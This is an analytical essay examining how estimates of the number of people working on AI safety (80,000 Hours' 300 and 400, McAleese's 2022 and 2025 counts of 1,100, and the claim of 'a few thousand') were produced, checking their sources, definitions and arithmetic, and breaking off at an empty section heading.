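Y is the number of people who have published X articles, C is the number who have published one, and n sets how quickly Y falls as X rises. An n of 2.3 fitted the Alignment Forum best. If C doubles, every Y doubles too, and so does the total number of articles. He concluded that output would grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

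This conclusion follows directly from the assumption that n stays the same as the field grows. If newcomers publish less than people already in the field, n rises and output grows more slowly than headcount. McAleese acknowledged that more posts do not necessarily mean faster progress, and that extra people help most when a large problem can be split into parts.

Figures McAleese gave in a later comment fit poorly with a constant ratio of publications to researchers. He cited *Understanding AI alignment research*, which found that the yearly number of Alignment Forum posts and preprints on alignment rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. That is more than a twentyfold increase, while the number of researchers in his model grew about fivefold over the same years. Much of the difference may come from the forum, which opened in 2018 and gave people somewhere to publish shorter work.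 McAleese noted that forum posts had grown much faster than preprints.

About a year and a half after the original post, Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had updated the count given the many new organisations. McAleese answered by applying the 28 percent rate to his total of 400, which gives about 580 people. The rate came from technical organisations only, and he had no comparable model for governance and policy. He suspected that the number of people working on AI safety had grown faster in academia than in new effective altruist organisations, in which case the true total could be much higher.

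## How 80,000 Hours arrived at 400 people

Readers of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* can apply for free one-to-one advice and introductions to people in the field. The charity's 2022 profile argued for choosing AI risk over other problems partly because only about 300 people were working directly on it. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at 80,000 Hours who had previously worked for the British government, produced that number.

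On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 FTE, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. The share doing technical research went up from about two-thirds to about three-quarters, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for technical research therefore rose from roughly 200 to 300, while the estimate for the other work stayed at roughly 100.

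Hilton called the new number an "improved estimate, rather than a notable change in the number of researchers". The estimate rose by a third in under four months because the method changed, so a graph of the two figures would misleadingly show growth in the field.

Hilton had already defended the lower figure to the reader who found 300 surprisingly few. He argued in part that nearly everyone working on existential risk from AI belonged to the effective altruism movement, which was itself small. He thought it had at most about 10,000 engaged members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on the long-term future or existential risk. He put the share working full-time on AI at 10 percent, though 300 people would be 3 percent of 10,000 members, or 15 to 30 percent of those focused on the long-term future or existential risk. The argument also holds only if almost no academics outside the movement work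 on the problem. Three months later, he included a model designed to count those academics.

### The inclusion rules

Hilton had four rules for deciding whose work to count, and each is easiest to understand through an example.

Hilton would leave out a physics graduate who quits her job and spends six months learning machine learning so that she can apply to safety teams, because she is still building skills. A doctoral student is harder to classify, because a thesis on AI safety is both training and research. McAleese gave Marius Hobbhahn as an example of someone studying AI safety for a degree.

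Hilton included engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on safety. An engineer who builds safety experiments at Redwood Research counts, but one who trains a general language model at an AI company doesn't, even if the company's safety team later studies that model. Hilton admitted that the boundary was uncertain, and it would be hard to apply to someone who maintains the computers that both engineers use.

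Hilton also counted only the time people spend on existential risk. A lecturer who works two days a week on AI systems that might seek power and three on bias in software for screening job applicants would add 0.4 to the total. The work on bias might also help with existential risk. Hilton thought this was true of a lot of research on AI ethics and safety, but he classed it as indirect and excluded it.

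The estimate also excludes people working on other problems, even if those problems affect AI risk. A diplomat trying to prevent a war between the United States and China doesn't count. Neither does a student organiser who persuades classmates to take up AI safety, although the classmates will count once they get jobs in the field.

When 80,000 Hours shared the estimate on LessWrong, a commenter objected to the phrase "directly working on x-risks" (existential risks). The commenter said it discounted many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from work that was included in the count, and that it encouraged an "us-vs-them" attitude just as more AI researchers were becoming concerned. There was also little agreement about which research would reduce the risk most, so nobody could be sure that the people counted were doing the most useful work.

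Hilton's stated rules depend on what the work is about, regardless of the researcher's motives. But he took most of his data from lists of people with ties to the AI safety community, so if two people run the same experiment, the one who belongs to that community is more likely to be listed.

### The three inputs

Hilton estimated the number of people in three ways, each time separating technical work from governance and strategy. The table shows his mean estimates in full-time equivalents (FTE), with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

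| Source | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's model, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's table, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

The earlier figure of 300 came from the AI Watch database alone. For the new estimate, Hilton went through the database again and looked at each organisation's total staff, its staff in 2022, and its number of researchers. This gave 347 people.

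In November 2022, a commenter on McAleese's post noticed that the AI Watch database lacked alignment researchers such as Mark Xu and John Wentworth, and apparently the whole of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where McAleese had counted ten researchers. Despite these gaps, AI Watch produced the highest governance figure of the three, almost twice McAleese's. A likely reason is that Hilton had to guess how many people at broad policy institutes worked on existential risk from AI, and guessed high.

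The second input was Leech's model from *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Hilton changed the share of academic work counted as relevant to fit his own definitions, added an estimate for academics in other fields, and divided the organisations in the model between technical and governance work. The result, 580, is by far the largest of the technical figures and the least certain, with an upper bound almost 15 times the lower one.

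This input doesn't fit Hilton's rules well, because Leech built it to capture indirect contributions, which Hilton wanted to leave out, and there are no data for separating direct from indirect work. The model also includes an 80 percent discount for effectiveness, which Leech set very high to get a lower bound. Hilton's methodology note mentions the change to the relevant share but not the discount. A count of FTE shouldn't include such a discount, because an ineffective full-time researcher still counts as one FTE. Removing it would multiply the academic part of the estimate by five.

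For the third input, Hilton made what he called minor changes to McAleese's table. One was probably to move the Center on Long-Term Risk to the technical side or drop it. McAleese had 86 non-technical researchers, with bounds of 41 and 203. Subtracting the center's five researchers, with bounds of 5 and 10, gives 81, 36 and 193, the governance numbers Hilton used. Hilton also seems to have treated the sums of McAleese's 95 percent bounds as a 90 percent interval.

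Hilton's technical figure of 267 is close to McAleese's total at the time, which was 272 before he added two academic groups in February 2023. Hilton therefore can't have removed many of the students and trainees among the 80 people in McAleese's "Other" row, although his own rules excluded people who were still building skills. He may have decided that they were already doing research. Removing the 31 SERI MATS fellows as well, if they were all in that row, would have cut 267 to 236.

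### Combining the estimates

Hilton combined the three results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and then takes a root (here the cube root, because there are three):

technical = ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance and strategy = ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The total is 419, of which 74 percent is technical. This matches the published "around 400" and "about three quarters".

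An ordinary mean would give about 348 technical and 111 governance workers, or roughly 460 in all. This is higher than the geometric mean mainly because of Leech's estimate of 580. A geometric mean treats double and half as equally far from the centre, so one large number affects it less. This suits estimates like these, which come from multiplying several uncertain guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But an ordinary mean would be better for someone who thought the three methods equally likely to be right and wanted the expected number of people.

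Leech's model still raises the total substantially. Without it, the geometric means of the figures from AI Watch and McAleese's table are about 229 technical and 111 governance workers. The total is then about 340, which is closer to the old figure of 300 than to 400. Most of the published increase therefore depends on Leech's model, the input with the widest interval. The trainees matter much less, since removing the 31 fellows would lower the final technical figure only from 312 to about 299.

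The close match between the totals in AI Watch (347) and McAleese's table (348) is partly luck, because governance makes up 44 percent of the first and 23 percent of the second. The two sources also cover many of the same organisations, so their totals should be similar even if both miss the same people. Leech's model overlaps with them too. It includes the staff of the main safety organisations as well as academics, and AI Watch was one of the lists Leech consulted to count them.

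The estimators also knew about one another's numbers. McAleese cited the 80,000 Hours figure of 300 in his post and said his own total was roughly in line with earlier estimates. Nothing suggests he adjusted his rows to match, and his readers made him justify many of them. But people tend to check a surprising result more carefully than one that fits what they have read.

Hilton's own part in the process is a stronger reason to discount the agreement between the estimates. He judged the AI Watch organisations himself, then altered the other two estimates to fit the same definitions. If those definitions were too strict, all three figures would be too low, and averaging them wouldn't correct the error. He hoped his mistakes would roughly cancel out, as they often do in a rough estimate with many steps, but that works only if the mistakes are independent.

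The width of the final interval also depends on how correlated the errors in the estimates are. Hilton assumed that the estimates were approximately lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the errors were independent, the intervals in the table would combine into a range of roughly 260 to 700 people. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be about 150 to 1,080. Hilton's interval of 200 to 1,000 lies between the two, so it allows for a good deal of shared error, but it is still much narrower than the 100 to 1,500 he gave for his first estimate.

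### The 800 people in complementary roles

Hilton estimated the number of support staff separately, using the organisations for which AI Watch had enough data. For each one, he calculated the ratio of researchers to staff in 2022. He then used the average ratio to estimate the number of support staff in the whole field. The mean estimate was 770, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 2,357, and 80,000 Hours rounded the mean to 800. Adding 800 to 400 would triple the total, to 1,200.

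The field cannot have only two support staff, because McAleese found two on the website of AI Impacts alone, a small research group with two researchers. The lower bound probably comes from Hilton's assumption that the ratio of researchers to support staff follows a normal distribution. Because the data are so uneven, that distribution includes ratios so high that organisations would have almost no support staff.

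The central figure is also doubtful, because averaging the ratios gives a tiny organisation as much weight as a large one. For example, if one group has 2 researchers among 4 staff and another has 45 among 50, the average share of researchers is 70 percent. That implies about 20 support staff for the 47 researchers, but the two groups have only 7. If small groups instead had fewer support staff for their size than large ones, the average would imply too few. Wiblin's rule of thumb that about half the staff do supporting work would give about 400 people, half of Hilton's figure.

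The updated profile from 80,000 Hours put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020. That works out to $125,000 per person for 400 people, a plausible cost for a researcher with overheads, but only about $42,000 per person for 1,200 people, which looks too low. This is a weak check on the headcount, because the headcount is for 2022 and funding had grown since 2020.

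The figure of 800 also covers only part of the complementary work that 80,000 Hours recommends. The roles that Hilton listed in the 2022 profile include journalism and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Few people in these roles would appear on a safety organisation's staff list.

### Two days of work

The estimate of 300 had taken Hilton three or four hours, and the new one took about two days. He stopped there because he didn't expect more work to change anyone's decision. The errors in the data were large and hard to fix, and a longer study would still have relied on his judgment about who counted as working on AI safety. His interval was meant to cover a range of plausible definitions, as well as uncertainty about how many people fit each one.

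He thought the change from 300 to 400 was proportionally large but not important for decisions, because the field was highly neglected either way. If the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, the change reduces that value by a quarter. Other parts of the case for working on AI risk are far less certain than the headcount. In the 2022 profile, Hilton put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10 percent, and noted that some experts thought it was as low as 0.5 percent while others put it much higher than 50 percent, more than a hundredfold difference.

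If counting complementary roles raised the estimate from 400 people to 1,200, the value of an extra person would fall by two-thirds on the same assumption. Hilton's reasons for stopping after two days don't apply to a choice that changes the result this much. A fair comparison with another problem would also have to count that problem's support staff. One reader of the 80,000 Hours post asked for similar estimates for other causes, which would have made the 400 easier to interpret.

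Another reader, Sanjay, asked how many people should be working on the problem, since the profile didn't make clear whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in October 2025 that a few thousand FTE seemed like the minimum, judging by the resources that similar problems had needed in the past. Both 300 and 400 are far below that, which supports Hilton's view that the difference was unimportant.

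People soon repeated the number without its definition. The forum post *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* said that about 400 researchers were working directly on AI alignment, but about a quarter of Hilton's 400 worked on governance, strategy or advocacy. By 2024, the number was familiar enough to appear in the title of another post, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. In 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced the profile with an article about AI systems that seek power, as Zershaaneh announced on the Effective Altruism Forum.

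## The 2025 recount of 1,100 and the claim of a few thousand

In September 2025, McAleese estimated that 600 FTE worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. His 2022 estimate was 400. He again listed organisations, estimated the FTE at each and added up the estimates. But this time he published no ranges, included some kinds of work that were missing from the 2022 table, and dropped that table's largest row.

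### How McAleese estimated each row

McAleese found the organisations with Google Search and Google's Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes a report. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme once called SERI MATS, also gave him data. When a reader asked whether the AI tool had also supplied the staff numbers, McAleese replied that he had visited the organisations' websites and made the estimates himself.

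For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn, what the organisation had produced and who was associated with it. He then wrote down a number he described as "an intuitive guess". In 2022 he had also asked people who worked at some of the organisations, but he doesn't mention doing so in 2025.

The 2025 tables omit the ranges and confidence ratings that the 2022 table had for every row. If the new technical total of 604 FTE is proportionally as uncertain as the old one, the true number is between about 440 and 820 when the errors in the rows are independent, or between about 220 and 1,220 when they all run in the same direction. The row that caused most of the uncertainty in 2022 is not in the 2025 tables, which should narrow these ranges somewhat.

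McAleese put CHAI at 10 FTE. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher there, called this a major undercount and estimated about 18 technical FTE, after allowing for people on the centre's website who don't work on safety. In 2022, McAleese had settled on 25 for CHAI. One row is weak evidence about the others, but this estimate was off by almost a factor of two even though CHAI has a public staff page. The estimates for companies, which publish less about their staff, could easily be further off.

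### The technical list

The table groups the technical organisations active in 2025 by the category McAleese gave them. Evaluations are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. LLM safety is work on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and RL safety is work on systems that learn by trial and error.

| Category | Organisations | FTE | Largest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) |
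| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| LLM safety | 14 | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| RL safety | 3 | 29 | David Krueger's group (15) |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research (6 each) |
| Eleven smaller categories | 16 | 60 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Total | 66 | 604 | |

McAleese wrote that the top three categories, by both organisations and FTE, were miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability. That is right for organisations, but by FTE evaluations rank above LLM safety, even though only three organisations do them: the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. All three date from 2023, so none could have appeared in the 2022 table.

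The categories are only a rough guide to what people work on, because each organisation falls under just one. For example, all 40 people at Anthropic count towards interpretability, although the company also studies whether models can keep hidden goals through safety training.

The ten largest of the 66 organisations have 287 FTE, almost half the total. The 38 smallest, with five FTE or fewer each, have 128 altogether. Small groups are the easiest to miss in a web search, but if McAleese missed 30 groups of that size, the total would be only about 100 FTE too low.

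Two totals for this list are in circulation because the original table mistakenly had two rows for Apart Research, a non-profit that runs hackathons and other research programmes. One row gave 10 FTE and the other 40. A reader asked whether one was for the core team and the other for hackathon volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake, and the corrected table has a single row of 30. The corrected post gives a total of 629 FTE, 604 of them active in 2025, while an uncorrected copy still gives 645, with 620 active. The other 25 belonged to MIRI's technical research, the Future of Humanity Institute and a group at New York University, which McAleese lists as having closed in 2024.

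The totals are slightly wrong in both versions of the table. The rows of the uncorrected table add up to 649, not 645. The corrected table has 69 rows that add up to 629, but its last line still gives 70 and 645. These errors don't change the rounded figure of 600. A more important problem is that McAleese never said who the 30 people at Apart are. If they include volunteers, Apart, a non-profit with a small core team, ranks level with Google DeepMind because the table counts people who may have worked with it for only a weekend.

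### What changed since 2022

The 2022 table covered only work to reduce existential risk. When a reader asked whether the new count was limited to misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended), McAleese answered that it included alignment, security, interpretability and evaluations, and so also covered misuse of AI by people. The wider scope is clearest in the security category, which includes companies such as Lakera and Gray Swan AI that help businesses protect their AI systems from attack. The category adds only 21 FTE, less than 4 percent, to the total, so removing these companies would change the count little.

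Training programmes and research hubs make a bigger difference. MATS has 20 FTE in the table, Constellation has 18 and the London Initiative for Safe AI has 10. Together with Apart, they total 78. McAleese doesn't say whether these are employees, trainees or both. MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022 alone, so its 20 are probably either staff or only some of the trainees. If they are staff who run the programme, 80,000 Hours would have counted most of them in complementary roles rather than direct work in its 2022 estimate.

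The new list drops the "Other" row, which counted 80 students, trainees and independent researchers. Only two individuals have their own rows, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, with one FTE each. Some of the people once in "Other" may now be in the rows for university groups and training programmes, but an independent researcher who belongs to no listed organisation isn't counted.

Counting trainees made little difference to the total of 400, but it could now change the technical figure by more than half. A writer who reviewed hiring in the field in spring 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships that year. If the average fellowship were three months of full-time work, they would amount to 500 to 625 FTE, about as many as McAleese's technical list. Some fellowships are part-time or shorter, so the true figure may be well below that.

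### Researchers outside safety organisations

Plaut thought McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organisations, which is a useful number but narrower than what McAleese claimed to measure. It leaves out people who do safety work at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. Plaut could vouch for this in academic technical research, his own area, and expected it to be true elsewhere. He also noted that not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but he expected this overcount to be smaller than the undercount.

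McAleese agreed. He said he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that this would miss, for example, a researcher who thinks of herself as working on language models and splits her time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category for such people.

Plaut answered that he also meant researchers who work more or less entirely on safety but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. Each of them would add a whole FTE to the count, while each person in McAleese's example would add only a fraction of one.

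There are probably a lot of both. The rows for university groups add up to about 130 FTE, including a student team at Harvard and 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Roytburg and Miller's data includes 1,233 authors with at least two safety papers. Some of them are not academics or have left the field, but 130 FTE still looks low for all the universities in the world.

China is the most obvious gap. Plaut noticed that the technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that describe their work as AI safety, and linked to one in Beijing as an example. The corrected list has one Chinese row, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTE. Plaut also suggested looking at American university programmes in "responsible AI", though he accepted that some definitions of AI safety might exclude them. McAleese had published no guidelines for what counted, and Plaut thought the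 post needed them.

Another reader believed the list was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work, and named several. McAleese had never come across those and said he would work on including them. If the missing organisations are like the small groups already on his list, they would add perhaps 100 or 200 FTE. To double the technical total, he would have to find many more people in universities or large companies, and searching for safety organisations is a poor way to find them.

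### Where "a few thousand" comes from

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which replaced Hilton's profile, cites the 1,100 and calls it a likely undercount, on the grounds that the count includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. This isn't quite true of McAleese's lists, which include the European AI Office and several university groups named only after their professors. But the reason is close to Plaut's objection, which is sound.

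The article then estimates that "a few thousand people" are working on major AI risks, and Qureshi gives the same estimate in similar words. Neither page has a calculation, list or range to support it, so readers can't tell how much of the estimate comes from missing academics, from support staff or from a wider definition.

The closest thing to an explanation is a reply to a reader on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, evidently written by Todd. The reader asked whether anyone had estimated how many people were working on each kind of AI risk. Todd answered that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer, unpublished estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). From his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He thought many of the other major risks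 got less attention.

Todd knows the field well, but his reply gives only an order of magnitude. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the website's figure. If thousands of people work on misalignment alone, the total for all major AI risks should be higher, unless both figures are in the low thousands.

A rough sum shows how the total could reach a few thousand. The pure safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found would take about 480 to 960 FTE a year to write, and the fellowships might supply another 500 to 625. Adding both to 1,100 gives roughly 2,100 to 2,700 FTE. Some of those authors and fellows are at organisations McAleese had already counted, so the sum counts some people twice. But the figure for papers is an average over six years in which their number rose steeply, so the figure for 2025 alone would be higher. Support staff and people who spend a day or two a week on safety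 would add more, especially to a headcount.

"A few thousand" is therefore believable for a headcount with a broad definition, but would be much harder to reach under the stricter rules Hilton used for his estimate of 400.

The definition has also become broader. Hilton didn't count diplomats who try to prevent a war between great powers, but Qureshi's list of the most worrying challenges includes such a war if AI helps to cause it. The list also includes easier access to biological weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, and the welfare of AI systems that might have interests. Someone who studies whether an AI system can suffer would probably count towards the new figure, but it is hard to see how Hilton could have included them.

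80,000 Hours partly acknowledges the difference by noting that not everyone in its estimate focuses on AI systems that seek power. In the same passage, it compares the new figures with Hilton's first estimate of 300 people for 2022, not his revised estimate of 400. The count of 1,100 is 3.7 times the first estimate but only 2.75 times the revised one, so using the older baseline makes the field's growth look larger for no good reason.

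No newer count has settled the matter. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough estimate in March, but only of safety staff at AI companies. The writer who reviewed hiring in spring 2026 had collected every post they could find on the subject and had feedback from Kidd, but still cited the 400 from 80,000 Hours as the latest high-quality estimate. They also wished someone would publish a reliable full-time total for 2026.

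### Comparisons with other fields

80,000 Hours uses its estimate to argue that AI risk is neglected. Both of its pages compare the few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and Qureshi adds the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. The charity's size is uncertain, as the sources 80,000 Hours cites give 3,000 and 4,459 employees. The charity says it has more than 1,000 scientists.

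The comparison is between everyone employed by one charity, The Nature Conservancy, and an estimate of how many people work on AI safety. The charity's employees include fundraisers, accountants and managers, and it isn't clear whether the few thousand include people in similar jobs at AI safety organisations. Its scientists are a better match for technical researchers. The charity has more scientists than the 604 technical FTE on McAleese's list, but probably fewer than the number of people in the 80,000 Hours estimate.

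AI risk is still neglected despite this mismatch, because each organisation employs only a small part of the people in its field. Even if half the World Health Organization's staff did supporting work, 4,000 would remain, and nearly everyone who works on public health works elsewhere. A full count for either field would be far larger than any estimate for AI safety.

The difference in breadth between the problems is harder to correct for. Environmental protection covers everything from city air to coral reefs, while the AI figure covers only the most severe risks. The gap would shrink if the environmental figure covered only the chance that climate change destroys civilisation, or if the AI figure included all work on fairness, privacy and regulation in AI. Qureshi also says that some serious problems are more neglected than AI in absolute terms, and suggests factory farming as an example.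 The case for working on AI therefore depends on the size of the risk as well as the headcount.

McAleese preferred to compare AI safety with large technical projects. A reader had contrasted his total with the number of people in jobs related to climate change, and another had objected that most "green jobs" are not research. McAleese pointed out that the choice of comparison could give almost any answer, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took Newton. He then listed projects he considered more similar:

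- the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000 researchers, and 3,000 FTE in manufacturing and logistics
- the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers at some 20 major centres
- the ITER fusion experiment, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists among 5,000 FTE
- the particle physics laboratory CERN, with about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators elsewhere

He got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are approximate at best. He took them as evidence that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The examples are weak evidence because all the projects worked except ITER, which is unfinished. A fair test would include efforts of the same size that failed. Another reader didn't rule out that a few thousand would be enough, but thought having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

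By McAleese's own comparison, his estimate of 604 technical FTE is between a fifth and a third of the research staff of such a project. If Todd is right that thousands of people already work on misalignment, the field may have reached that size, though without the shared plan that the genome researchers had.

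## Counting governance, policy and advocacy workers

The other half of McAleese's 2025 estimate, about 500 FTE, covers governance, policy and advocacy. These people are harder to count than technical researchers because their job titles don't show which risks they work on. A policy fellow at a think tank, for example, might spend the week on loss of control over AI, on copyright or on both.

Many of the institutes that employ governance, policy and advocacy workers study ethics, competition and labour as well as catastrophic risk. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, gives examples of organisations only partly concerned with AI. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) manages expenses for 26 research groups, but many of its projects have nothing to do with AI. Non-Trivial, which offers mentors and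 scholarships to young researchers, puts an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its money and effort into people working on AI risk. The contractor thought it odd to count a fifth of such an organisation as part of the AI safety field, and expected these cases to become far more common.

Some people were also listed at more than one organisation. One funder of safety groups held senior positions at four, so anyone adding up staff pages would count him four times.

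McAleese dealt with mixed institutes by guessing what share of their staff focused on AI safety:

FTE counted = total FTE at the organisation × share working on AI safety

A staff page can show how many people work at an institute, but it seldom shows what share of their time goes to AI safety. For an institute with 40 full-time staff, a share of one quarter gives 10 full-time equivalents (FTE), and a share of three quarters gives 30.

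### How readers changed the 2022 table

The first version of McAleese's non-technical table, in September 2022, came to 93 researchers. Within hours, a commenter, Mauricio, went through it row by row and argued for about 55. The table shows the first version, Mauricio's proposal and McAleese's final version. SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

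| Row | First version | Mauricio | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI and BERI | 15 | 0 | Deleted |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and CSER | 15 | At most a few | 7 |
| CSET | 10 | A few | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | About 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | At most a few | Moved to technical table |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | At most a few | 4 |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 10 | No change | 20 |
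| Rethink Priorities | Not listed | 8 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | Not listed | About 5 | 5 |
| Other | Not listed | Not listed | 10 |
| Three unchanged rows | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 93 | About 55 | 86 |

Mauricio proposed cutting the combined count for eight organisations from 65 researchers to about 14. Most of the reasons were easy to check. For example, SERI and BERI had no full-time research staff, and GoodAI's research plan didn't mention public or corporate policy. McAleese agreed about SERI and BERI, and lowered most of the other figures after rechecking the organisations' websites.

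He didn't change his mind about CSET. He thought it had a core group of about five researchers, with 20 to 30 others, and counted more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. Mauricio replied that CSET had well under ten safety-focused researchers, citing someone in a position to know. Both could be right, because AI governance research doesn't necessarily address existential risk.

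The cuts and the GoodAI move removed 40 researchers from the table and additions brought in 33, so the total fell by only 7 even though most of the rows had changed. Ten of the 33 were extra staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. Another eight were added because Peter Wildeford commented that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had an AI governance team of that size.

The new "Other" row was for researchers outside the listed organisations. McAleese found about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance". About eight belonged to people he hadn't already counted, and he entered 10. Mauricio thought four was closer. Counting four people in this row and three at CSET would lower the final total from 86 to about 73, so the two had settled much of their disagreement.

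McAleese gave a range of 41 to 203 around the estimate of 86, again by adding up the rows' lower and upper bounds. CSET's upper bound of 40 accounts for about a quarter of the gap between 86 and 203.

### The 2025 table

McAleese's second non-technical table lists 45 organisations and 489 FTE, and its rows add up to those totals. The text of an early version of the post gives the same figures. The text of the later version gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE, but the table is unchanged. McAleese had told a reader that he would add more AI companies and could lower one of the other estimates, which may explain the difference.

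The table below shows the twelve largest rows, with the 2022 figure where there was one.

| Organisation | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | – | 50 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 10 | 40 |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | 25 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| CSET | 10 | 20 |
| Epoch AI | 4 | 20 |
| PauseAI | – | 20 |
| The Future Society | – | 18 |
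| AI Objectives Institute | – | 16 |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 15 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | – | 15 |
| AI Now Institute | – | 15 |
| All other rows | 53 | 210 |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

These twelve organisations make up 57 percent of the total. McAleese also categorised each row. The 16 "governance" rows have 223 FTE, the 17 "research" rows have 161 and the nine "advocacy" rows have 79. The remaining 26 FTE are at a support service for whistleblowers, a one-person watchdog and Epoch AI, which he labels as forecasting.

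The table no longer has an "Other" row, so it leaves out independent researchers and academics outside the listed organisations. If this group's share were the same as in 2022, it would number over 50. More than 300 people on Google Scholar now use the "AI governance" tag, but researchers choose their own tags, and much of AI governance has nothing to do with existential risk. One reader who follows social science said there was now a "gigantic literature" on governance and on policies to prevent existential risks from AI.

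### The Leverhulme Centre, from 10 to 4 to 25

An organisation's estimated headcount can change a lot without any change in the organisation itself, as it did for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The first 2022 table listed 10 researchers there, with a range of 5 to 70 and low confidence. Mauricio pointed to a page on the centre's website that listed five people. McAleese had already counted one of them at CSER, and another didn't seem to focus on safety, which left three.

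When McAleese looked again, he found 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, but many of them also worked elsewhere. He cut the estimate to 5 and, after another comment from Mauricio, to 4, with a range of 3 to 10.

Three years later he put the centre at 25. That is more than all the fellows he had found in 2022, so the new figure looks like a count of most of the research staff. A reader named Sean, who worked there, said the centre covered a very broad range of topics in governance, ethics and the humanities. He thought that "maybe a quarter" of the 25 were relevant to governing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly:

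25 × ¼ ≈ 6

An increase from 4 to 25 would mean the centre's safety work had grown sixfold, whereas an increase from 4 to 6 is within the error of either estimate. Even the 6 may be too high for a table of non-technical work, because one of the two groups Sean had in mind mainly does technical evaluation of AI systems and uses the results to advise on policy.

Sean's figure of a quarter was a guess, but he had inside knowledge of the centre. McAleese replied that he had estimated the relevant share at each organisation himself, might have set some too high, and could lower this one. The published table still lists 25 for the centre.

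The correction removes 19 FTE, about 4 percent of the total. It matters more if other rows have the same fault. Sean expected similar overcounts at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. A quarter of its 15 FTE is about 4.

### Government staff

Three government bodies account for 85 of the 489 FTE: the European AI Office with 50, the UK AI Security Institute with 25, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, with 10.

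The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act for the most general and capable models. Only part of it deals with safety. According to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* (2025), it has six units, including ones for robotics, health and life sciences, and AI for societal good. It had more than 100 experts a year after its launch in June 2024. The Commission later reported more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants.

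The most useful official figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. In 2026 she told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. McAleese's figure of 50 for September 2025 was therefore well below the size of the whole office but probably above that of the safety unit at the time. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so its place in the non-technical table is debatable too.

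A wider definition would also include the unit for regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from August 2026, reports that the two units have 71 people in total and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. The office has had trouble filling posts, as the title of Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* indicates, so planned posts don't reliably predict future headcount.

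McAleese's two tables list 75 FTE at the UK institute, 50 technical and 25 non-technical. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in early 2025 that it seemed to have over 150 staff. He was arguing for a much larger AI Office, so he had a reason to stress the contrast, and his figure presumably includes support staff. If it is roughly right, McAleese counted about half the institute's staff. The non-technical total could therefore be too low for the UK body and too high for the European one.

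### What the 2022 definition would leave out

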